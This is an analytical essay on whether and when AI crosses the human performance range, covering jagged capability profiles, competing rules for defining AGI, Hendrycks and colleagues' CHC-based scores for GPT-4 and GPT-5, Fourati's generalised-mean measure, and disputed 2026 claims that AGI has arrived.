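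After the 2016 result, seven algorithms were compared on 311,604 images from American veterans, as Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes. Each caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders. So the 2016 result doesn't mean that AI in general is now ahead of specialists. When AI exceeds the human range depends on whether one looks at the best system in a study or a typical one.

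The board games and StarCraft show that when programs take a long time to cross the human range, several skills can be in it at once. Programs for chess, draughts and Go were all in the range from 1987 at the latest until 1994, and programs for chess, Go and StarCraft were all in it from 1998 to 2006. The four were never all in it at once, because draughts programs left it four years before StarCraft came out. If programs for each game had entered the range when they did but crossed it in three years, only chess and draughts could have overlapped.

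AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) reports that AI took three years to go from beating untrained people to beating a trained person at identifying what photographs show. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the test allows five guesses for each one. A program first beat untrained people in 2012, and in 2015 another slightly beat a person who had studied the categories. The untrained group was five people, the researchers and a few friends, and their median score was 81%. The trained score came from the better of two annotators, so exceptionally talented people might do better still.

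The slow crossings are evidence against the quick passage through the human range that Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* also questions Yudkowsky's inference from the similarity of human brains. Harmful mutations appear in every generation and can make people differ widely in ability, even though their brains share the same basic design. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine is easy to improve. AI Impacts therefore thinks the similarity of human brains is weak evidence about how long AI will take to get from mediocre to excellent.

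Future crossings may not take decades as these did, for several reasons. Most of the examples are games. People also tend to stage contests in fields where both sides have a chance, so they may never record a crossing that takes only a few months. And all these crossings ended before general-purpose language models, which acquire many skills from the same training. Genewein and colleagues report that models are reaching the top of new benchmarks faster and faster, although a benchmark may cover only part of a skill. AI Impacts adds that AI could cross the human range much faster if it began to improve itself.

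Even if a system crosses the human range slowly, some of its abilities may be far above that range and others far below it while its overall performance is within it. A chess program with the same rating as a grandmaster may calculate far more positions but judge some of them much worse. People could still outplay programs in parts of the game long after Deep Blue's victory.

### Speed, copying and memory

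An AGI would have some advantages over people whatever its profile of skills, simply because it is software. Genewein and colleagues list six:

- It can take in and produce information very quickly. Current language models can read several books in seconds.
- More computing power can speed up its thinking, or let it consider more possibilities at once.
- It can hold far more in working memory and memorise far more than a person can.
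- It can move from one computer to another, perhaps even while running.
- Its operators can copy it exactly, including what it has learned so far, and can pause or restart the copies as needed.
- Copies can share their experience directly, so that what one has learned can help train the others.

A system could therefore be at the median in all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties and still be nothing like an average person as a worker. No test of a single system can measure the effect of running a thousand copies.

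Copying matters because skilled people are scarce. Grace (2026), in the blog post *AI*, describes AI as the industrialisation of cognitive labour, which until recently came almost entirely from human brains and so was slow to expand. A firm that needs a thousand more accountants has to find or train them. If it had one AI that could do the job, it could start a thousand copies, each with everything the first had learned.

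Running more copies of an AGI gets more work done, but not necessarily better work. A thousand people who can each check an invoice will check about a thousand times as many invoices as one person, but a thousand median chess players in consultation probably won't beat a grandmaster. Genewein and colleagues think that large groups of AGIs might become superhuman even if no member is a genius. They leave open whether this would work for most research and development or only for a narrow set of problems.

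The memory advantage is also incomplete. Models have memorised large parts of the internet, but Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after training, as a large open problem. An early AGI might know far more than any person but be slow to learn how a particular office works. Digital computers may also use more energy than brains for the same work.

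The first AGI might be too expensive to copy widely. Grace distinguishes AI that can do what a person does at any cost from AI that can do it for a person's wages, and she thinks the first could come years earlier. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively, that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold every year. At that rate, an AGI that initially cost a hundred times as much as a human worker would cost the same as the worker in a little over three years. Its developers would presumably keep improving it in the meantime, so the affordable version would exceed people by more than the first one did.

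### Why a superhuman calculator doesn't count

A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, and this worries almost nobody. If the first AGI were superhuman only in that way, it would hardly be worth predicting.

AI Impacts came across this problem when it considered a different definition of human-level AI, under which a machine qualifies if its superhuman talents make it competitive with a person overall, despite the human skills it lacks. Companies already pay more for some machines than they would for a worker, so on that definition a microscope might count as superhuman. But a microscope has no goals and can't do a scientist's job. A machine can be worth as much as a person without having the abilities that make people interested in human-level AI.

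According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, people usually think of intelligence as a single ladder, and so treat a machine that excels in a narrow field as a subhuman "narrow AI". Genewein and colleagues similarly exclude AlphaGo, which plays only Go, from superintelligence. So it matters how many skills are superhuman and how much a system can do with them.

*Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses siblings to illustrate breadth. It may be hard to say who is ahead if you and your sister are each better at one thing, but it would be silly to call you equals if she is better at two thousand things. In the ten-skill model, the profile with one skill at 3 is something like an average person with a built-in calculator, while the profile with nine skills at 3 could outperform most professionals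 in nearly any field.

A single skill can also matter a lot if enough depends on it. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI recently found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. These flaws let someone with limited access to a computer take fuller control of it. Finding them is as narrow a task as playing Go, but it affects far more people, whether the AI's user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

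Tools also complicate the comparison. A person with a calculator does arithmetic about as well as any office job requires, so a machine that is better at arithmetic has little advantage over that person. The same may become true of other skills as people use AI more. Genewein and colleagues fix their standard for AGI at what individuals can do today, because better technology would otherwise keep raising it. But an AGI can combine its skills in ways that separate tools can't. Someone has to decide which sum to do on a calculator, while an AGI could read a contract, work out what the client owes and write the program that sends the bill.

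AI Impacts keeps the stricter definition, under which human-level AI must be at least as good as a person at everything. It warns that some predictions about such an AI may come true earlier, while AI still lacks some human skills.

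## The view that AI skills will stay uneven and never line up with the human set

Some writers expect AI to become far more powerful while keeping its own mix of strengths and weaknesses for a long time, perhaps permanently. If the first AGI is the system whose last weak skill has just reached the human level, AGI arrives on a definite date, even if nobody notices at the time. These writers doubt that this date will come, or that it will matter much if it does.

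The claim that AI will stay uneven can mean three different things:

- At a given date, AI is much better at some tasks than at others, compared with people.
- As AI improves, its weak skills stay well behind its average.
- Some of its skills never reach the human level.

AI's weak skills can lag behind its strong ones forever and still exceed the average person's. Suppose a system's average skill matches the human average and its weakest is two standard deviations lower. If every skill then rises by three standard deviations, the weakest will still be two below the system's average, but it will be one above the human average. The system will be as uneven as before and better than the average person at every skill.

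Few people dispute that AI is uneven today, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls its capabilities "jagged". But a list of current failures is weak evidence of what the next model will get wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends retesting every failure on each new model, because almost all the results it discusses on this point come from models that developers have since replaced. An argument that this unevenness will last must explain why new weaknesses will appear or old ones will persist.

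### Feedback, context and opponents

Helen Toner offers several such reasons in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025. Toner works at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. She cites models that correctly answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. She also cites a version of Anthropic's model Claude that ran a small shop in the company's office. It chose stock, set prices and made sales, but passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15.

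Toner thinks this unevenness may last, for four reasons. Many people expect it to be temporary. Some of them predict a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could take over a remote employee's job without any change to how the office runs. Toner also mentions a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner that labels successive models as a preschooler, an elementary-school pupil and a smart high-school student, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher.

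The first reason is that some skills are easier to get feedback on than others. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best when success is easy to check. This is why models have improved so quickly at mathematics and programming. It may take years to find out whether a business strategy was good. Planning a child's summer from a list of camps is also hard to score, even though it isn't intellectually demanding.

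Tasks also differ in how easily a model can get the information it needs. A programmer can paste code into a model. A colleague of Toner's who manages CSET's finances has to use several awkward university systems, know which guidance documents are out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception. Toner suspects that developers who built an AI to do this at Georgetown would have to start again elsewhere.

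Another difference is whether anyone is trying to make the AI fail. A research team that uses AI on its own data has no opponent. An AI agent on the open web may meet people who try to trick it, and a military system certainly will.

Finally, many jobs that seem purely cognitive have a physical side. An event planner can do most of the work online but learns something by walking through the venue. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his experiments and has to figure out why they don't quite work. A senior scientist could advise him by video call, but that advice would draw on decades of hands-on experience.

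Toner's argument assumes that these differences between tasks will persist even as models improve overall. It would be weakened if models trained mainly on checkable problems improved just as quickly at business strategy and office administration, or if an AI that could work as a drop-in remote worker arrived before companies had reorganised themselves around AI. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, treats the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Some of the best attempts to measure this gap are still odd experiments, such as a real café where an AI manager deals with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

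Toner accepts that AI may eventually be better than people at most or all things. She compares the transition to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The temperature will even out in the end, but the intense hot and cold swirls before then are what matter to anyone living through the process. The order in which abilities arrive affects who gains power and how others respond, and so what developers build next. Teams of people and AI could stay useful for a long time because people can cover for the AI's weak points. Anyone hoping to use AI to defend against biological or cyber attacks should work on those uses now, since those abilities might otherwise be among the last to arrive.

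### Bottlenecks and sudden advances

The term "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment in which 758 consultants worked with an AI model. Using it helped them a lot on tasks within its abilities but made their results worse on an equally hard task outside them. In *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick (2025), who helped coin the term, responds to the writer Tomas Pueyo's picture of an AI frontier that keeps expanding until even its weakest parts are beyond human ability. In that picture, AI might always be worse at running a vending machine than at other tasks and still do it better than any person.

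Mollick thinks AI might become extremely capable without ever being able to do everything people do. His main example is memory. Language models don't learn permanently from new tasks, and this may be harder to fix than researchers expect. A system with that weakness could be superhuman in many fields and still struggle with many ordinary jobs.

Even a small weakness can prevent AI from automating a whole job. *On Jaggedness* (Dominic Coey, 2026) uses a simple model in which the chance of completing a job is the product of the chances of completing each step. If a job has ten steps and an AI succeeds at each 99% of the time, it finishes the job about 90% of the time. If it succeeds at one of those steps only 50% of the time, it finishes the job about 46% of the time. Making the other nine steps perfect would raise that only to 50%, while raising the weak step to 99% would bring it back to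 about 90%.

Mollick expects that when progress seems to stall at a bottleneck, AI companies will concentrate on it, and that fixing it will make many abilities useful at once. He calls such a bottleneck a "reverse salient", the historian Thomas Hughes's term for a single problem that holds back a whole technical system. For example, models could summarise a book for a slide presentation more than a year before they could make attractive slides, because they had to write each slide as code. Once Google's image generator could produce readable text and accurate diagrams, its software could draw every slide as a picture.

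Some of Mollick's bottlenecks have little to do with skill. In one study, GPT-4.1 took two days to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are thorough summaries of medical research. This would have taken people about twelve work-years, and the AI was more accurate than the human reviewers. It still needed a person's help because it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. Better tools might solve both problems without any change to the model. Clinical trials are slow because recruiting and monitoring patients takes time, which would delay a human scientist just as much. These cases are good evidence that AI will take time to change medicine, but weaker evidence that its skills will never match people's.

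Mollick's view depends on new weaknesses continuing to matter after developers fix the old ones. He says every sudden advance so far has left more places where people are needed. He still described the frontier as jagged in *The twilight of the chatbots* in June 2026, though he thought progress was speeding up. His view would be weakened if AI gained reliable long-term memory and later advances then left people with fewer and fewer tasks to take over.

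His account also allows for something that would look much like a moment of human parity. If poor memory were the only thing holding AI back on hundreds of tasks, fixing it could bring AI to the human level in all of them within months. AI would already be far above that level in most of the skills those tasks require.

### Incomparable to people long after AGI

Boaz Barak (2023), a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *The shape of AGI* that AI will remain "incomparable to humans" for an extended period after AGI arrives, possibly longer than it took to reach AGI. He defines AGI as a system that can do most of the tasks in most remote jobs at an above-median level. This definition allows for a mismatch between AI and human skills, because a system can meet it while still being bad at a minority of tasks.

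He assumes that AI's abilities grow with the logarithm of computing power, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount of ability. He expects the computing power a given sum can buy, including the effect of better algorithms, to grow tenfold every five to ten years. If each tenfold increase raised every skill by one human standard deviation, a skill that started two standard deviations below the human average would take 10 to 20 years to reach it. By then, a skill that started two standard deviations above the average would be four above.

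The wait would be much shorter if developers also spent more. Barak cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost 100 times as much to train as GPT-3.5, and OpenAI released the two within about a year of each other. If computing power grew a hundredfold every year, the weak skill in this example would catch up in one year. Barak says the relationship between computing power and ability is very uncertain.

Slow growth alone wouldn't make AI incomparable to people, since all its skills could rise slowly together. The argument depends more on Barak's other premise, that no single number measures general intelligence, or even the ability to do a particular job. A single rating can measure how well a chess program plays, but a model that does half as well as a person at a job probably does some parts better than people and others much worse. More computing power will also improve some of those parts more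 than others. GPT-4 did better than the median student in a wide range of school exams, but it lost at tic-tac-toe and failed to recognize that it had lost. Barak expected developers to fix some of these oddities without making the model's overall mix of skills like a person's.

Barak and Mollick disagree about how smooth progress will be. Barak points out that a job involves many abilities, so their average rises gradually even if each one appears suddenly. Mollick expects long delays followed by sudden advances, because one weak step can spoil the whole job. Who is right about a particular job depends partly on whether a person can take over the steps that AI does badly. If a person can, each improvement is useful straight away, but otherwise most improvements help little until AI can do the weakest step.

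Barak cites translators, who increasingly check computer-generated drafts, as evidence that jobs adapt. He also cites a finding that automation eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator. But an occupation can survive for reasons other than skill. Barak thinks voters care more about whether politicians share their values than about how clever they are, so AI might not replace politicians even if it could do everything they do.

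His view would look wrong if a modest increase in computing power took AI from novice to expert across whole jobs, including the tasks earlier models did worst. Employers could then replace people without rearranging the work. In his account, that did not happen with translation or self-driving cars.

### Whether people are general

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether the human set of skills is a sensible target. The group includes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning. They argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and that people think their intelligence is general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but they consider him good only by the standards of a species that is bad at chess, since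 it isn't difficult to write a program that plays much better.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

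One proposal would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). An SAI could learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. It would be judged by how quickly it learns new skills instead of how many it already has. One could still ask whether a system learns bookkeeping or carpentry faster than an average adult, and the answer might well differ between the two.

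The paper argues that AI will specialise because its resources are limited. It cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which, roughly, no learning method is better than any other on average across all possible problems. But nearly all of those problems are meaningless to people, so while the theorem rules out a system that excels at everything computable, it has little bearing on whether one system could do everything people do.

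A more practical concern is negative transfer, in which training a model on one task makes it worse at another because the two compete for the same capacity. The group therefore doubts that an AI that can fold laundry and also predict how proteins fold would match a specialist model at the protein task. They make an exception for models that send each task to a specialised part of themselves, which makes the argument harder to test. A single model that matched the best specialists in many unrelated fields at a similar cost would seem to refute it, but the group could say that the model had specialised internally. That distinction may not matter to a customer who can use one system for everything.

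The four works need different claims about how long unevenness will last:

| | Weak skills stay behind AI's average | Some skills never reach the human level |
|---|---|---|
| Toner | Needed for the years of transition | Not needed |
| Mollick | Needed for his bottlenecks to keep appearing | Needed only for his suggestion that AI may never fully overlap with people |
| Barak | Needed for a long period after AGI | Not needed |
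| Goldfeder and colleagues | Needed for the skills each system has learned | Rejected, since an SAI could learn any human task |

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make a stronger argument for permanent gaps. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they expect people to keep outperforming machines in some ways for as long as brains and AI have different designs. Different designs are a good reason to expect different mistakes, but they don't show that AI will always make more mistakes than a person at some task. Coey notes that AI has steadily caught up in abilities that evolution favoured, such as recognising faces and using language, and he sees no obvious reason why scientific judgment should be different.

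The claim that some gaps will never close also depends on how finely one divides up the tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes systems that answer one question correctly and then fail on another that looks almost the same. If every question counts as a separate task, there will probably always be one that some person answers better than the AI, just as there is between any two people. It would be much more surprising if AI stayed permanently below the median adult in a whole faculty, such as memory or social cognition. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether jaggedness is a fundamental property of AI or only a result of comparing AI with people.

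### Whether a capable learner would repair its own weaknesses

The main reply to all these arguments is that a sufficiently capable AI would find its own weaknesses and fix them. Morris and colleagues think AI will probably stay uneven, but they concede that a sufficiently advanced AGI, or perhaps a superintelligence, might direct its own learning until it had no relative weaknesses left. Toner also says that people who expect automated AI research to remove the unevenness might be right.

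*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) gives this view some theoretical support. It treats uneven skills as a consequence of how training effort is distributed, and derives a minimum amount of unevenness from how concentrated that effort is. If this is right, an AI that controlled its own training could make its skills more even by putting more effort into whatever it did badly.

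But effort isn't enough to repair a skill. A system also needs something to practise on, a way to tell whether each attempt worked, and time for the results to come in. These requirements vary a lot between skills. Suppose learning a skill takes twenty rounds of practice, each building on the results of the last. The testing would take twenty minutes in total for programming if each test took a minute, but ten years for business strategy if each round's results took six months. A thousand copies of the system could try a thousand strategies in each round, but each round would still take six months.

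A better learner might need only two rounds, or could learn a lot from records of what other companies did. A person can learn to run a business within a single career, so an AI with the same opportunities that learned as much from each experience shouldn't need longer. Self-repair is therefore a good reply to the claim that some learnable skills will stay below the human level forever, but a weaker reply to Toner and Barak, whose arguments require the gaps to last only for years or decades.

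An AI that retrained itself to fix its weak skills wouldn't necessarily end up with a human mix of skills either. An AI good enough at research to do this is probably already much better than most people at programming and mathematics, and the retraining wouldn't remove that lead.

An AI system may also be weak at the skills it needs to improve itself. If it doesn't notice its mistakes, it can't choose what to practise, and if it can't learn permanently from experience, it won't keep the improvement. Human researchers would have to fix those two weaknesses, or build a system that could retrain its successors, before AI could do the rest itself.

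## Whether the weakest, the average or the most useful skill decides what counts as AGI

A lasting weakness delays AGI only if the definition of AGI doesn't allow for it. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived often agree about what the systems can do and apply different rules:

- **Floor rule.** A system is an AGI when every skill in the set is at or above the human median.
- **Average rule.** A system is an AGI when its average is high enough, so strong skills can make up for weak ones.
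- **Usefulness rule.** A system is an AGI when it can do enough valuable work, whatever its gaps.

System B has five skills at a z-score of 3 and five at −3, so it fails the floor rule. It just passes the average rule if the required average is the human average. It passes the usefulness rule only if its owner can give tasks that need the five weak skills to someone else.

### How far apart the floor and the average are

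In the ten-skill model, the weakest skill is on average 1.54 × J below the system's mean. With a J of 0.91, a system whose mean had just reached the human median would qualify as an AGI under the average rule, even though its weakest skill would be 1.4 standard deviations below the median, near the 8th percentile. If every skill then improved by half a standard deviation a year, the system would meet the floor rule 2.8 years later. With a J of 1.5, the weakest skill would start near the 1st percentile and the wait would be 4.6 years.

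The choice of rule also affects whether the first AGI will resemble an average person. If the average skill decides, the first AGI would be average overall, with some skills well above the median and some well below it. If the weakest skill decides, it would arrive later and be well above average at most things.

Most people would fail the floor rule too. If human skills have a correlation of 0.5, someone whose average is at the median has a weakest skill near the 14th percentile. Compared with that person, an AI with one skill at the 8th percentile isn't very unusual, which is a fair argument for the average rule. The argument is weaker for a system that can't do something at all.

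### A score based on human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a "well-educated adult". Its list of skills comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the basis of most modern intelligence tests.

CHC theory comes from factor analysis, in which researchers give many short tests to a large group of people and look for scores that rise and fall together. If people who do well at one kind of memory test also tend to do well at another, researchers attribute both results to a shared ability. The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning, at the bottom.

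According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one influential version lists 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six of them, including smell, touch and bodily movement. They split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, and combined two kinds of speed into one. This left ten domains, each worth 10% of the total:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
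|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit can't solve | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what one has recently learned | 0% | 0% |
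| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58%.

The framework divides each domain's points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has two points for deduction, four for induction, two for understanding what other people believe, and one each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 got full marks for three of these and half marks for induction. It got nothing for adaptation, which includes a card-sorting test where the player infers a hidden rule from feedback on which moves were right. The framework describes tasks but does not fix a set of questions, so anyone can grade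 a model by hand, but two graders may disagree.

GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage is hard to compare with anything in people. Someone who knows a lot of history must have stored it, so a history test is indirect evidence that their long-term memory works. But GPT-5 acquired its knowledge in training and then kept nothing from one conversation to the next. CHC theory describes which abilities go together in people, and the same ones may not go together in machines.

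A system can score at most 10% in each domain. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics, and a model that proved new theorems would get the same. The scores therefore show where a system falls short of people but not how far it exceeds them, so they can't be used to calculate J.

Hendrycks and colleagues' total score is an average, but they count only 100% as AGI, which requires full marks in every domain. Their definition is therefore a version of the floor rule. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads it the same way and concludes that the systems scored in 2025 do not qualify. It also notes that the definition doesn't settle whether a system has to act on its own or need only perform well when prompted.

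The standard is also higher than the median person's ability. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the tests, which takes more than a college degree. A typical graduate would presumably fall short in at least one area.

The 57% figure is too old to show much about how close the best current systems are to AGI. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although developers had released many stronger models by then.

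### Strengths that hide weaknesses

A system can sometimes use a strong skill to get around a weak one, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". Their main example is using the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, in place of long-term memory. A model that can't retain last week's work can reread the whole project every morning. This is slow and expensive, and they expect it to fail on tasks that depend on days or weeks of accumulated experience.

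Search is another example. A model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up, and the user sees a correct answer either way. But looking up facts doesn't give the model a lasting memory of its own experience. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real fix might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's internal settings as it works.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that people who mistake these workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive. But people also use workarounds. An office worker with a poor memory may keep a diary, and nobody thinks less of the work. If having a model reread its files were cheap enough and worked for months at a time, an employer would have no reason to care that the model had no memory of its own. Under the usefulness rule, a workaround counts for as much as it achieves, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still requires the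 underlying ability.

### Fourati's objection to averages

Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that an average lets exceptional ability in some domains offset complete failure in others. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia, and they recommended publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Fourati wants a single number that falls sharply when one domain is very weak.

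He uses generalised means, a family of averages that differ in how much weight they give to low scores. If the n domain scores are s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1, the generalised mean with exponent p is:

Mₚ = [ (1/n) × Σ sᵢᵖ ]^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, but its limit is the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight. As p goes towards minus infinity, only the lowest score matters, so the family ranges from the average rule to the floor rule.

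Fourati averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1, which means dividing the area under the curve by the width of that range. Because a score of zero would break the calculation, he replaces it with one millionth.

Suppose a system has 100% in nine domains and a much lower score in the tenth:

| Tenth domain | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
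| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 93% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% | 56% |
| 0%, counted as one millionth | 90% | 25% | 0% | 38% |

The measures hardly differ when the weak domain is at 50%, but they come apart completely when it is near zero.

GPT-5's area score is 24% and GPT-4's is 7%. For GPT-5, Fourati uses the earlier total of 58% as the ordinary average, and the geometric mean is 16%. He also considers a future model that matches GPT-5 except that it scores 30% in long-term memory storage. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be more than three times as high, at about 54%. This fits the idea that fixing one bottleneck can make many other abilities useful.

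But the area score depends heavily on Fourati's choice to count a zero as one millionth. If Fourati had counted it as 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% and its area score about 36%. No test of memory can distinguish one millionth of a person's ability from one hundredth, but the choice between them changes the area score by half. Fourati also argues that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on a difficult set of reasoning puzzles. But the area score and the puzzle results measure different things, so their closeness could easily be a coincidence.

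A bigger problem is that the formula treats all ten domains alike. A deaf professor with full marks in everything except auditory processing would have the same area score as the amnesiac system, 38%. Nobody would conclude that the professor lacked general intelligence, because reading can do most of what hearing is for. An inability to learn anything new is much harder to work around. The importance of a weak skill depends on how many other tasks require it, and neither the ordinary average nor Fourati's measure reflects this.

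Both measures reach 100% only when every domain does, so the same systems count as AGI under either one. The only difference is how close to AGI an unfinished system scores.

### Enough usefulness despite gaps

The usefulness rule is based on a system's value instead of the list of skills. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this rule because a narrow technology can be extremely valuable. The iPhone, for example, has earned billions of dollars without being intelligent.

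In April 2025, Ethan Mollick suggested that two new models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, could credibly count as "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He described them as superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but so unreliable in others that users often needed expertise to know where to trust them. He acknowledged that a calculator is also superhuman at some things and useless at others, but argued that the models were different because they could do many kinds of intellectual work, including tasks nobody had trained them for. He said he didn't know whether they were AGI in the usual sense.

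Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, offered a more specific test in March 2026, when he described AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that an analyst, Gil Luria, thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do this in theory, but called it hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an AI agent alone, had built such a business. Such a company also needs customers, good timing and some luck, and very few people have ever built one. Nearly everyone would therefore fail the test, and a system with one brilliant idea and many weaknesses might pass it.

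How useful a system is also depends on whether one accounts for the help it needs. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It did, but he had to supervise it for three hours. The model would pass a test that checked only whether the playlists moved, even though it saved him no time.

If nobody is available to help with a job, the usefulness rule works much like the weakest-skill rule, because one weak step can spoil the whole job. Gaps are harmless only if a person or another program can fill them. As companies reorganise their work around AI, the same system could therefore become an AGI under the usefulness rule without improving.

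### Claims that AGI has arrived

In early 2026 Nature published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They argued that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. They wanted fair comparisons with people, without bias towards human ways of thinking. Their position is closest to the average rule, since it treats broad competence as sufficient and doesn't require a machine to match people in every skill.

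Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the comment confuses good test results with intelligence. They require a system to be reliable in unfamiliar situations, to pursue goals on its own and to resist systematic failure. These requirements set a minimum standard for how dependable a system must be. They reject definitions based on benchmarks or economic value.

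This disagreement is partly about the threshold. Mollick agrees with Quattrociocchi and colleagues that models do impressive work and often need people to check it, but only Quattrociocchi and colleagues think this rules out AGI. The disagreement is also about the evidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues doubt that high scores show the skill a test is supposed to measure, because developers may train models on very similar questions. They also cite an experiment in which people and models judged how reliable news sources were. The two groups often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while models gave confident answers. If that pattern is general, a test that counts only correct answers will overrate the models, whichever skill decides what counts as AGI.

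Some of their other evidence is less convincing. They point to studies from 2023 that found AI could do only a small share of the tasks in most jobs, and to forecasts of modest economic growth from AI. The studies are old by the standards of the field, and slow growth is only indirect evidence about ability, particularly for people who don't think economic value should define AGI. One of the definitions they appeal to, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, also comes with a formula that takes a weighted average of a system's performance over many environments, so success in some can offset failure in others.

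The release of Astra in September 2026 prompted new claims about AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that when people look back on AGI's creation, "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days after the launch, Huang wrote that AGI had arrived, this time without mentioning his billion-dollar test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a threshold, so there is no way to tell which rule they were using. It also warns against combining the abilities of different systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it.

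ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI tests, called Astra's results a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, the kind of skill a system learns least well decides whether it counts as AGI. Astra solved most of the test's game levels in fewer moves than the median human player, but the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which many things people learn lack.

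Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Roytburg reports that Marcus also asked whether Huang, whose company sells AI chips, had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Marcus has his own test, a list of ten tasks drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. In their view, a system that can do eight of them would provide strong evidence of general intelligence. This rule falls between judging a system by its weakest skill and judging it by its average, because a system can fail two tasks but can't make up for a third failure by excelling at another task.

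The list includes tasks many people can do, such as laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours, but also writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly anyone can do. Forrester, a consultancy, complains that such tasks shift the standard from AGI towards superintelligence. The complaint is reasonable for the screenplay, at least if AGI is compared with an average person.

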